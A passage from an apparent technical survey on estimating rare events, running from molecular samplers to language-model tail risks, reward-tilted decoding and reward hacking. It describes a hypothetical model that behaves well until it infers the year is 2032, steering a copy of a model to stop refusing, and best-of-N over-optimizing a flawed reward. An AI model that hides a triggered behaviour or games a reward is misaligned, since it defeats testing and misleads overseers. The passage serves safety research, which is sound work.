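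Having too many samples of a shape is much less harmful than having none, because the weights can scale down the excess. For alanine dipeptide, Rehman and colleagues followed earlier work in adding extra copies of the rarest state to the training data. But this works only if someone already knows the state exists.

### Boltzmann emulators

A Boltzmann emulator learns to produce samples from the Boltzmann distribution but doesn't provide their densities. BioEmu, a 2025 model of protein shapes, is one example. Emulators are meant to find a protein's main shapes with roughly the right frequencies, and their networks don't need invertible layers or compute-heavy density calculations.

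Suppose an emulator produces 70 percent folded and 30 percent unfolded arrangements of a protein, when the true proportions are 90 and 10. We can compute the energy of every sample, but the energies alone aren't enough to correct the proportions. An unfolded arrangement may have a higher energy than a folded one, but there are many more ways to be unfolded. To weight each sample correctly, we would have to divide exp(−E/kT) by the model's probability density at that sample, which the emulator doesn't provide.

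Olsson and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the two kinds of model need different tests. They recommend that papers on Boltzmann generators report the effective sample size, which requires no reference simulation. Many papers instead compare energy histograms, but a model can produce the right energies while getting the molecule's shapes wrong. In one example they cite, a flow had a good test likelihood and plausible plots of the molecule's angles but modeled a rare state wrongly. Its effective sample size was about 3 percent, similar to some of the peptide results above. They also recommend comparing samples with independent data wherever possible, because the effective sample size can't reveal missing states.

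Emulators can be tested only against independent data, and Olsson and colleagues warn that the usual data are inadequate. Several widely used sets of simulations cover only 10 to 100 nanoseconds per molecule, which is too short to capture most slow changes. If a model correctly predicts a rare shape that the simulations missed, the prediction looks like an error. In one study, a model predicted states that were absent from both its training and test data, and much longer simulations later confirmed that the states were real.

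The choice of statistic also matters. A popular one measures how far each atom moves from its average position. In a long simulation of part of a protein that switches slowly between three states, Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same values within each state as in the whole simulation. An emulator that produced only one of the states could therefore still match the simulation on this statistic. They recommend statistics that depend on the proportions of the states, such as the folding free energy, −kT × ln(folded/unfolded), which laboratories can measure. In the example above, the true value is −2.2 kT, while the emulator's samples give −0.85 kT.

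Olsson and colleagues don't estimate how common these problems are. They ask for comparisons with enhanced sampling, a set of established methods that push a simulation over its barriers, because chemists would otherwise use those methods rather than plain simulation. For a model of a single molecule, the computing time needed to produce the training data also counts. If the data and training take 500 hours of computing and each later calculation saves 5 hours, it takes 100 calculations to recover that time. A model that works on new molecules can recover the time across many molecules, but only across the kinds on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

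## Rare outputs of language models: expected values that sampling misses

Suppose each answer from a model has a one-in-a-million chance of doing a million dollars of harm, and otherwise does none. The expected harm per answer is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 dollar. If we estimate this by averaging the harm over 10,000 sampled answers, the chance that none is harmful is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99 percent, and the estimate is then 0 dollars. In nearly all the other runs, one answer is harmful and the estimate is 1,000,000/10,000 = 100 dollars.

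The estimate is right on average, but no single run can come close to 1, because the only possible results are 0, 100, 200 and so on. A run without harm also has an estimated standard error of 0, like the MCMC chain stuck in one well. After 10,000 harmless answers, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the probability of harm is below about 3 in 10,000, so the expected harm could still be as high as about 300 dollars. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent of the true value takes 100 million samples.

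Scoring doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can list all the harmful answers and add up their probabilities.

### A test with known answers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several estimation methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. The models always output the token with the highest logit, the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability, so all the randomness comes from the inputs.

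The experiments used eight input distributions, each of which drew every token independently. One produced hexadecimal digits, another produced Spanish tokens, and a third produced "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Each model was run on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution, and the targets were 256 tokens that it produced between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each estimation method was limited to the computation of 65,536 model runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would miss a one-in-ten-million token more than 99 percent of the time.

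Plain sampling records only whether the target token had the highest logit. The logits also show how close it came, and all four methods use this information to make up for the missing samples:

| Method | Inputs it runs | Scores it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) | Inputs with helpful tokens made more common | Each token's average effect on the target's logit; the input's probability under both distributions |
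| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) | Inputs from an MCMC search | The target's logit for the whole input; the input's original probability |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | Ordinary inputs | Logits for new combinations of the model's internal values |
| Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) | Ordinary inputs | The gap between the target's logit and the highest one |

The first two methods, ITGIS and MHIS, search for inputs that produce the target and correct for the search with importance weights. ITGIS adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. MHIS can also favor combinations of tokens, such as two matching tokens at the end of the input, because it samples each input x with probability proportional to p(x) × exp(target's logit/T), where p is the original distribution and T is a constant.

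QLD can estimate the target's probability without finding an input that produces it. For each input, it saves the 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

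Suppose the target wins only if both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have an unusual first part, about 6.6 have an unusual second part, and probably none has both. Recombining the parts gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 6.6 × 6.6, or 43, have both. The estimated probability is therefore 10^(−8), which is correct if the parts are independent.

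GLD, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the two logits and uses the curve to estimate how often the gap reaches zero.

Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This loss depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so an error by a factor of ten counts the same at 10^(−5) as at 10^(−9). An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. GLD barely improved on guessing the same probability for every token. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

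### How the error measure affects the ranking

An estimate of zero has an infinite error under this formula. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They found that without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates were consistently too high.

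Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much like the method for counting matchings. It starts with a population of internal values drawn from a fitted distribution and keeps those that come closest to producing the target. It then copies the values it kept, varies the copies with MCMC, and repeats. If each of nine rounds keeps a tenth of the population, the estimated probability is 10^(−9). The method beat QLD on all three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be what a safety audit needs.

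The differences for the rarest tokens are uncertain. A token with probability 10^(−9) appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of about 48 percent. The tests are also far from realistic. Wu and Hilton note that a filter could easily block a single bad token, and that the behavior people worry about involves long outputs or actions.

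### Rare harmful answers to a fixed question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 full answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

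Another model judged the answers, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge can distort the results. If it wrongly labeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63 percent of the requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer. Olmo's figure was much lower, which suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an altered copy of the model. Adding a fixed vector to the copy's internal values makes it less likely to refuse. Both versions are autoregressive, so the importance weights are easy to compute.

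Over a long answer, these ratios could vary greatly. One remedy is to have the altered copy generate only the first few tokens and the original model generate the rest, so that the probabilities of the later tokens cancel. Suppose the original model starts to comply with probability 0.0001, the altered copy does so with probability 0.5, and every answer that starts this way is harmful. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 250 of 500 samples are harmful, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5 percent of that value. A plain sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95 percent of the time.

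The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per request, so they can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. The altered copy must also produce the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If it rarely produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, as with the molecular shapes that a flow almost never generates.

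### From a small test to a large deployment

Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore also needs to estimate the risk from requests that were not in the test. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the largest values in a small sample to predict the largest values in a much bigger one. According to Parulekar and Liu, Erik Jones and colleagues applied it to language models in 2025, using each test query's probability of producing a bad behavior to forecast how the risk grows at the scale of deployment.

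Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the probability of harm is above 10^(−6) for 100 queries, above 10^(−5) for 10, and above 10^(−4) for one. Each time the threshold rises tenfold, a tenth as many queries exceed it. If this pattern continues, a million queries should include about one with a probability of harm above 0.1, although no query in the test came close to that level.

Angell and colleagues report that this approach, combined with their importance-sampling estimates, accurately predicted both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. But the forecast depends on the pattern continuing and on future queries resembling the test queries. The second assumption would fail if someone were searching for a dangerous query.

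### Training against rare bad answers

Rare outputs are also hard to train away. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it. If that probability is one in a million, a training run with 100,000 samples has about a 90 percent chance of never producing the answer.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to find such answers. Its target distribution is proportional to

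p(answer) × exp(−β × reward)

where p is the current model's probability and β is a positive constant. This favors answers that have a low reward but that the current model might still produce. The second model only approximates this distribution, so importance weights correct its samples. Training then lowers the current model's probability of producing them, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

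Zhao and colleagues want the second model to cover many kinds of bad answers, so they train it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from the one used for Parallel WaveNet. This direction penalizes omissions heavily.

In a toy experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a small model complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. With outputs this short, they could add up the probabilities of all the outputs on a list of bad words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the total quickly at first and then made little further progress. The new method continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. Each training step of the new method took about twice as much computation, so the researchers gave it half as many steps.

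### Estimates without examples

Apart from QLD and similar methods, these approaches need to find examples of the rare event, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the probability of that hash as 2^(−256).

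*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers might be unable to forge documents that lead it to that inference. But someone who could examine the model's internals might find the separate checks it uses and estimate how often each one succeeds.

In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10^(−6). Its probability is then 10^(−18), and seeing it once would take about 10^18 samples. Estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately takes only about three million samples.

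ARC's Matching Sampling Principle generalizes this idea. It is a conjecture that, for every type of network, some "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate the average output at least as accurately as N samples would, in about the time it takes to run the network N times. The algorithm receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights.

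ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights predicts an average output of 0. If 100 tested inputs all give 1, the sampling estimate of the average is 1, while the mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n unless the analysis gives a reason for the other inputs to give 1 as well.

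An explanation could satisfy a naive version of the principle just by stating the answer, so the current version requires accurate answers, on average, to many related questions about the same network.

### Cumulants in random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed an algorithm of this kind for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between taking weighted sums and applying a fixed function to each result. The algorithm estimates the average output of one particular network with random weights, over inputs that are independent Gaussian numbers.

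A common choice for the fixed function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives an average output of 0.399. Estimating the average from 10,000 samples instead would leave a typical error of 0.006.

The next layer takes weighted sums of many such outputs. In a wide network these sums are nearly Gaussian, so the algorithm can apply similar formulas. To account for the remaining differences, it tracks statistics called cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the values differ from a Gaussian distribution. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

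For networks of fixed depth with polynomial functions between layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error, if that error is small enough. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and equal computation, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

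The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeded a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. For probabilities near one in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was less than 30 percent of the probability, while sampling's would be about ten times the probability.

### Trained networks and real inputs

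These results don't yet apply to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as partly structured and partly random. Identifying the structure would probably require observing the training process. Even for a trained network with only 432 parameters, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that matching the accuracy of sampling would be "a major research breakthrough".

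Real inputs are another obstacle, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes fitting a distribution to a sample of real inputs and then calculating the network's average output under that distribution. The proposal allows sampling the inputs but not the network's behavior, on the grounds that training may have shaped the network to fool its developers, while nothing has shaped the inputs that way. ARC has spent little time on this problem. For rare events, the fitted distribution would have to be accurate for unusual inputs, which appear least often in the sample.

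### When a mechanistic estimate is wrong

A mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong if its assumptions are false. If the three conditions in ARC's example always occurred together, the catastrophe would have a probability of 10^(−6), a trillion times the estimate. Three million ordinary samples would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing this mistake. The guarantee for the cumulant method is an average over random weights, whereas the error formula for sampling holds for any network.

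ARC concedes in its essay that an estimator based on such assumptions "could have terrible performance". It replies that when an assumption fails, it fails for a structural reason, and that an explanation including this reason would correct the estimate. For example, all three conditions might depend on the same internal signal. This reply makes the principle hard to refute, because ARC can attribute any failure to an incomplete explanation. It also doesn't help someone who relies on an incomplete explanation without knowing it.

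A more practical version of the principle is that an algorithm that observes training can find a good enough explanation in about the time training takes. The finished network alone may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. According to the essay, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

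## Text reweighted by a reward: a target that can be scored but not sampled

To find rare bad answers, Zhao and colleagues trained a model toward the distribution p(answer) × exp(−β × reward). Without the minus sign, the formula describes the answers developers usually want, which have a high reward but which the original model might still have written. The reward can come from a network trained on human preferences, a program that checks answers, or another language model that grades them.

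### Reward minus a penalty

Always giving the answer with the highest reward would make every reply to a question the same, and rewards are often wrong about strange answers. The usual compromise is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model. If p is the base model's distribution over answers y to one question and q is the new one, the quantity to maximize is

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

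The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products p(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z, to get a distribution π:

π(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to maximize is then β log Z minus β times the divergence from q to π. That divergence is zero if q equals π and positive otherwise, so the best distribution is π, which is called the reward-tilted distribution.

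Suppose a question has three possible answers, and β is 1:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 27% |
| B | 0.0999 | 1 | 0.27 | 8% |
| C | 0.0001 | 10 | 2.20 | 65% |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 3.37. Always giving answer C would earn a reward of 10 but incur a penalty of log(1/0.0001) = 9.2, leaving 0.8. The tilted distribution earns 6.6 on average and incurs a penalty of 5.4, leaving 1.2, which is log Z.

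Scoring an answer up to the normalizing constant Z takes one pass of the language model and one evaluation of the reward. We can tell that C should be 2.4 times as common as A without knowing any other answers. But the formula doesn't give us a way to choose the first word. We could draw answers from the base model and reweight them, but only about one in 600 batches of sixteen draws would contain C.

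### Endings, grammars and sharpening

Several other tasks have the same form. To make a text end with a given word, we can set the reward to 0 if it does and to minus infinity if it doesn't. The factor exp(r/β) is then 1 or 0, and Z is the probability that a text sampled from the base model ends with that word. Filling a gap in a text also means conditioning on the text that follows it.

A grammar works the same way, with a reward of 0 for texts that follow it. The common shortcut is to block every token that would break the grammar and renormalize the rest, but this changes the relative probabilities of the allowed texts. Suppose an answer must have exactly two words. The model starts with "It" 90 percent of the time, and then has a 1 percent chance of stopping after the next word. The other 10 percent of the time, it writes "Probably not". Both first words are allowed, so a program that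 blocks tokens still starts with "It" 90 percent of the time, then forces the answer to stop after the second word, as in "It depends". But among the model's own two-word answers, only 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or 8 percent, start with "It".

Sharpening makes probable texts more probable by raising each text's probability to a power α above 1 and renormalizing. The reward is then (α − 1) log p(y), with β set to 1. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed this "power distribution" to improve a base model's reasoning without training. The paper cites evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning mostly produce reasoning that already had a high probability under the base model.

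They also prove that lowering the temperature, the usual way to sharpen a model's text, produces a different distribution because it sharpens each token separately. Suppose a text starts with a (probability 0.6) or b (probability 0.4). Ten equally likely endings can follow a, so each of those complete texts has probability 0.06. Only one ending can follow b, so that text has probability 0.4.

| | Weight of a | Weight of b | Result |
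|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring whole texts | 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 | 0.4² = 0.16 | b, 82% of the time |
| Squaring token by token | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.4² = 0.16 | a, 69% of the time |

Token-by-token sharpening favors a because a is the more probable first token, but every text that starts with a is much less probable than the only text that starts with b.

### The expected future weight of a prefix

An exact token-by-token rule does exist. Let L(prefix) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might continue a prefix. The tilted probability of the next token t is then

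p(t | prefix) × L(prefix + t) / L(prefix)

In the squaring example, exp(r/β) is the probability of the whole text, so L(a) = 0.06 and L(b) = 0.4. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, as in the table. For a grammar, L is the probability that the text will be grammatical, which is 0.01 after "It" and 1 after "Probably". For the empty prefix, L equals Z.

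*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) notes that the exact rule sums over every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with the remaining length. We can estimate L by sampling some continuations, but this often misses rare ones with a large weight. If answers A, B and C all start with the same word, L for that word is 3.37, but sixteen sampled continuations usually don't include C, so they give an estimate of about 1.17.

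### Why no general shortcut exists

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing these quantities exactly is #P-hard even for a condition as simple as a fixed length. In their construction, a model writes random bits that assign values to the variables of a logical formula. The text then ends if the bits satisfy the formula, and otherwise the model adds one more symbol before ending.

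The earlier formula "(x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3)" has five solutions among eight assignments, so the model's text is exactly three bits long with probability 5/8. As with the OR-gate circuits, computing this probability would give the number of solutions, even though each next-symbol probability is easy to compute. Sampling under the condition that the text is three bits long is also hard, because every such text the model produces is a solution, so even an approximate sampler could find solutions to any satisfiable formula.

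Conditioning on a beginning is easy, because the model can continue from it. Conditioning on an ending is also tractable for models that need only a small, fixed amount of information about the preceding text. Pachet and Roy suggest their results explain why language models often miss a required meter by one syllable. But the theorem concerns models built around difficult formulas, so it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, such as poor syllable counting.

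For diffusion models, the difficulty of sampling depends on the form of the reward. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows that sampling is easy when the reward is linear. If the reward is v·x, the tilted distribution's score function at each noise level is the original score function evaluated at a shifted point, plus a constant vector. The ordinary sampler then works without retraining.

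Sampling can be intractable even when the reward only penalizes the square of a single weighted sum. Suppose each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 at random, and the reward is −(d + 5)(w·x)², where w is a list of d whole numbers. The reward is high when the signs split the numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the signs +, − and − give a perfect split, because 3 = 1 + 2. If a perfect split exists, the tilted distribution gives such splits a total probability of at least 200/201. Finding one is NP-hard in general, so no efficient sampler exists unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. The proof uses very large numbers, and Moitra and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists when the numbers are small.

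Sampling is easier when the reward favors a large square. The factor exp(s²/2) is the average of exp(zs) over standard Gaussian values of z, so the sampler can first draw a suitable z and then sample text under the linear reward zs. This is efficient when the reward contains only a few such squares.

### Drawing several answers and choosing one

The most common approximation is best-of-N, which draws N answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Soft best-of-N instead picks one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). This is importance sampling followed by a random choice. In the three-answer example, the methods return:

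| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Best of 16 | 19% | 81% | 0.2% |
| Soft best of 16 | 78% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Best of 10,000 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| Soft best of 10,000 | 42% | 13% | 45% |

With more draws, soft best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution, while best-of-N becomes more concentrated on the highest-reward output than the tilted distribution is. With 100,000 draws, best-of-N returns C almost every time. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that, under some assumptions about the rewards, best-of-N approximates a tilted distribution whose β shrinks as N grows. Additional computation therefore changes which distribution best-of-N approximates.

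Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, give a known bound on the divergence from the tilted distribution to the output of soft best-of-N:

log(1 + V/N)

V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the base model divided by the square of its mean. In the example, V is about 4,260, so guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 41,000 draws. Hard best-of-N has no such guarantee. To reduce the computation, Rowan and Khisti draw candidate reasoning steps from several small models and use importance weights to correct for the difference.

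Khalaf and colleagues propose drawing N from a Poisson distribution and adding one. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this "best-of-Poisson" method comes very close to a tilted distribution. Its divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 larger than that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. Replacing each reward with its percentile spreads the rewards evenly, but it also changes the target. Answer C would then score barely higher than B, and the method would still need thousands of draws to find C.

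### Rewriting part of an answer

MCMC can build on a good partial answer instead of starting over. Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, starts with an ordinary answer and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the answer.
2. Keep the text before it and have the base model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new answer with probability min(1, exp((new reward − old reward)/β) × old length/new length).

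The base model's probabilities cancel because the same model proposes the new endings. The method therefore needs only text and rewards, and could work with a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden.

Suppose that in the three-answer example, the answers had equal lengths and every step rewrote the whole answer. The chain would take about 10,000 steps to reach C for the first time and then stay there for about 19,000. In the long run it would spend the correct 65 percent of its steps at C, but finding the first C would take as long as with independent draws. MCMC helps when answers can improve one part at a time, for instance if a correct first half already raises the reward.

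QAlign takes a majority vote over the answers in the chain. Compared with a single sampled answer, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 35 percent on GSM8K and 98 percent on a harder variant, using a reward model trained for mathematics. It also did better than best-of-N and than weighted majority voting, which applies importance weights to independent answers.

Karan and Du use similar moves to sample from the power distribution, usually with α = 4. Their program writes a block of text, repeatedly picks a random point and rewrites everything after it, and then adds the next block. With 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block, a full-length answer takes about 43 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, because each rewrite replaces half the existing text on average. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that most of this work is wasted because the model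 is almost certain of its next token at most positions, so they start the rewrites near positions where it is uncertain.

Power sampling doesn't always help. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base with problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, accuracy rose from 9.6 percent with ordinary sampling to 13.8 percent with power sampling, but always choosing the most probable token reached 13.3 percent with far less computation. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both solved 10.0 percent. Power sampling also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. Sharpening may favor such texts because each further repetition can be highly probable once a model starts repeating itself, much as maximizing probability alone favored silence in the WaveNet experiments.

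### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo writes many answers in parallel and reallocates effort while they are still incomplete. The "twisted" version uses an estimate of the future weight L, called a twist function. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the steps at each token:

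1. Extend every partial answer by one token, favoring tokens with a high estimated future weight.
2. Compute a weight for each partial answer to correct for the difference between the proposals and the target.
3. Draw a new set of partial answers in proportion to these weights, so that promising ones are copied and others disappear.

The squaring example shows the effect in a simplified version that extends the answers with the base model alone. Of 100 partial answers, about 60 start with a and 40 with b. With exact values of L, their total weights are 60 × 0.06 = 3.6 and 40 × 0.4 = 16, so the new set has about 18 answers that start with a and 82 that start with b, which are the correct proportions.

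Without L, the program would weight the prefixes by their probabilities and keep about 69 copies of a and 31 of b. The weights at the next token would correct these proportions, but by then most of the computation would have gone to the wrong branch. In a long text, the program might discard every copy of a good beginning before its advantage affected the weights.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) introduces a way to train a network to estimate L for language models. It also gives bounds on log Z that can be used to measure how far a sampler is from its target, although the upper bound requires an exact sample from the target.

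Learning L is difficult when the target is rare. Kim and colleagues used a small story-writing model and multiplied the probability of each story by a toxicity classifier's score raised to a power. Rejection sampling is exact here, but it accepted only 0.99 percent of stories with a power of 1 and 0.06 percent with a power of 10. They therefore trained the base model on the sampler's output, learned a new twist function, and repeated the process. The divergence from the target to the proposals fell from 7.97 to 7.02. At a divergence of 7, the proposals still give a typical target story about 1,100 (e^7) times less probability than the target does.

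Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, estimate L by writing a few trial continuations, so they don't need to train a twist function. To save computation, they do this only when deciding whether to rewrite duplicated partial answers with low rewards. They compared methods on Qwen2.5-7B, taking some of the results from earlier work. The figures are percentages of problems solved on MATH500, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science):

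| Method | Uses a reward while generating | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | No | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | No | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling with MCMC | No | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Power sampling with sequential Monte Carlo | No | 71.6 | 68.3 | 31.3 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo without L | Yes | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with estimates of L | Yes | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
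| Reinforcement learning on mathematics (GRPO) | No, only in training | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

The HumanEval reward runs unit tests on the code, which gives the two methods that use it a large advantage. The fairest comparison is between those two, where estimating L and rewriting weak answers together added 9 points. The full method reached 94 percent on a subset of 82 programming tasks but used about 144,000 tokens per task.

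The fourth row shows the method from *Power-SMC* (2026), which extends many answers in parallel and runs 7 to 40 times faster than power sampling with MCMC. It matched or beat the MCMC version in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

### Training a sampler

Reinforcement learning can do this work in advance by changing the model's parameters. The usual objective is the reward minus the penalty from the start of this section. A model falls short of the best possible value by exactly β times its divergence from the tilted distribution. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) uses this identity to measure how well a learner samples when it doesn't know the reward in advance. In the three-answer example, the base model falls short by 1.12, and a model that always gives answer C falls short by 0.43.

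Training therefore fits an autoregressive sampler to a target that we can already score. Afterwards, each answer takes one ordinary run of the model, and we can compute its exact probability under the trained model. Faria and Smith note that training is expensive, requires access to the model's weights and builds in a single set of preferences. They add that it spreads the model's capacity over all questions, so the approximation may be poor for any particular one.

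Training can also miss rare answers. If C never comes up in training, the model will learn to produce A 77 percent of the time and B 23 percent. Its objective will be 0.16 when it could be 1.22, but the difference can't be detected from its samples. As with the WaveNet student, the objective penalizes omissions only lightly.

### When the reward is wrong

So far, a better sampler has meant a better result, but that is true only if the reward is accurate. Suppose answer C is actually harmful, with a true value of −10, and the reward model gives it 10 by mistake. The average results would be:

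| Method | Measured reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best of 16 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Best of 10,000 | 6.7 | −6.0 |
| Exact tilted distribution | 6.6 | −6.4 |

Best of 16 does well because it almost never finds C. An exact sampler finds it 65 percent of the time.

This failure is called over-optimization or reward hacking. Leo Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of it in 2022, which Faria (2025) describes in *Sample, Don't Search*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. As best-of-N moved further from the base model, the reward model's score kept rising, while the score from the "gold" model that stood in for human preferences peaked and then fell.

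*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the loss can keep growing with N. In some cases, best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at least 0.17 × ε × √N, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers. Quadrupling the number of draws therefore doubles this minimum loss. The bound holds only for a limited range of N, because the loss can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

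Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one peak or trough as N increases, which is too broad. Suppose an answer has a value of 1 if the reward model ranks it between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The average value is then 0.70 for best-of-20, 0.10 for best-of-1,000 and nearly 1 for best-of-100,000. The conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as the reward model's ranking rises.

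### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

If the true reward has a single peak, a developer can search for it. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of answers with both measured and true rewards to choose N, or to choose β for soft best-of-N. In one experiment, they made a reward model wrong about only the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers to a prompt. From about 50 draws upward, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved a true reward about 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Where over-optimization appeared, tuning avoided the decline in true reward. When the reward model was always misleading, the best setting was to ignore it.

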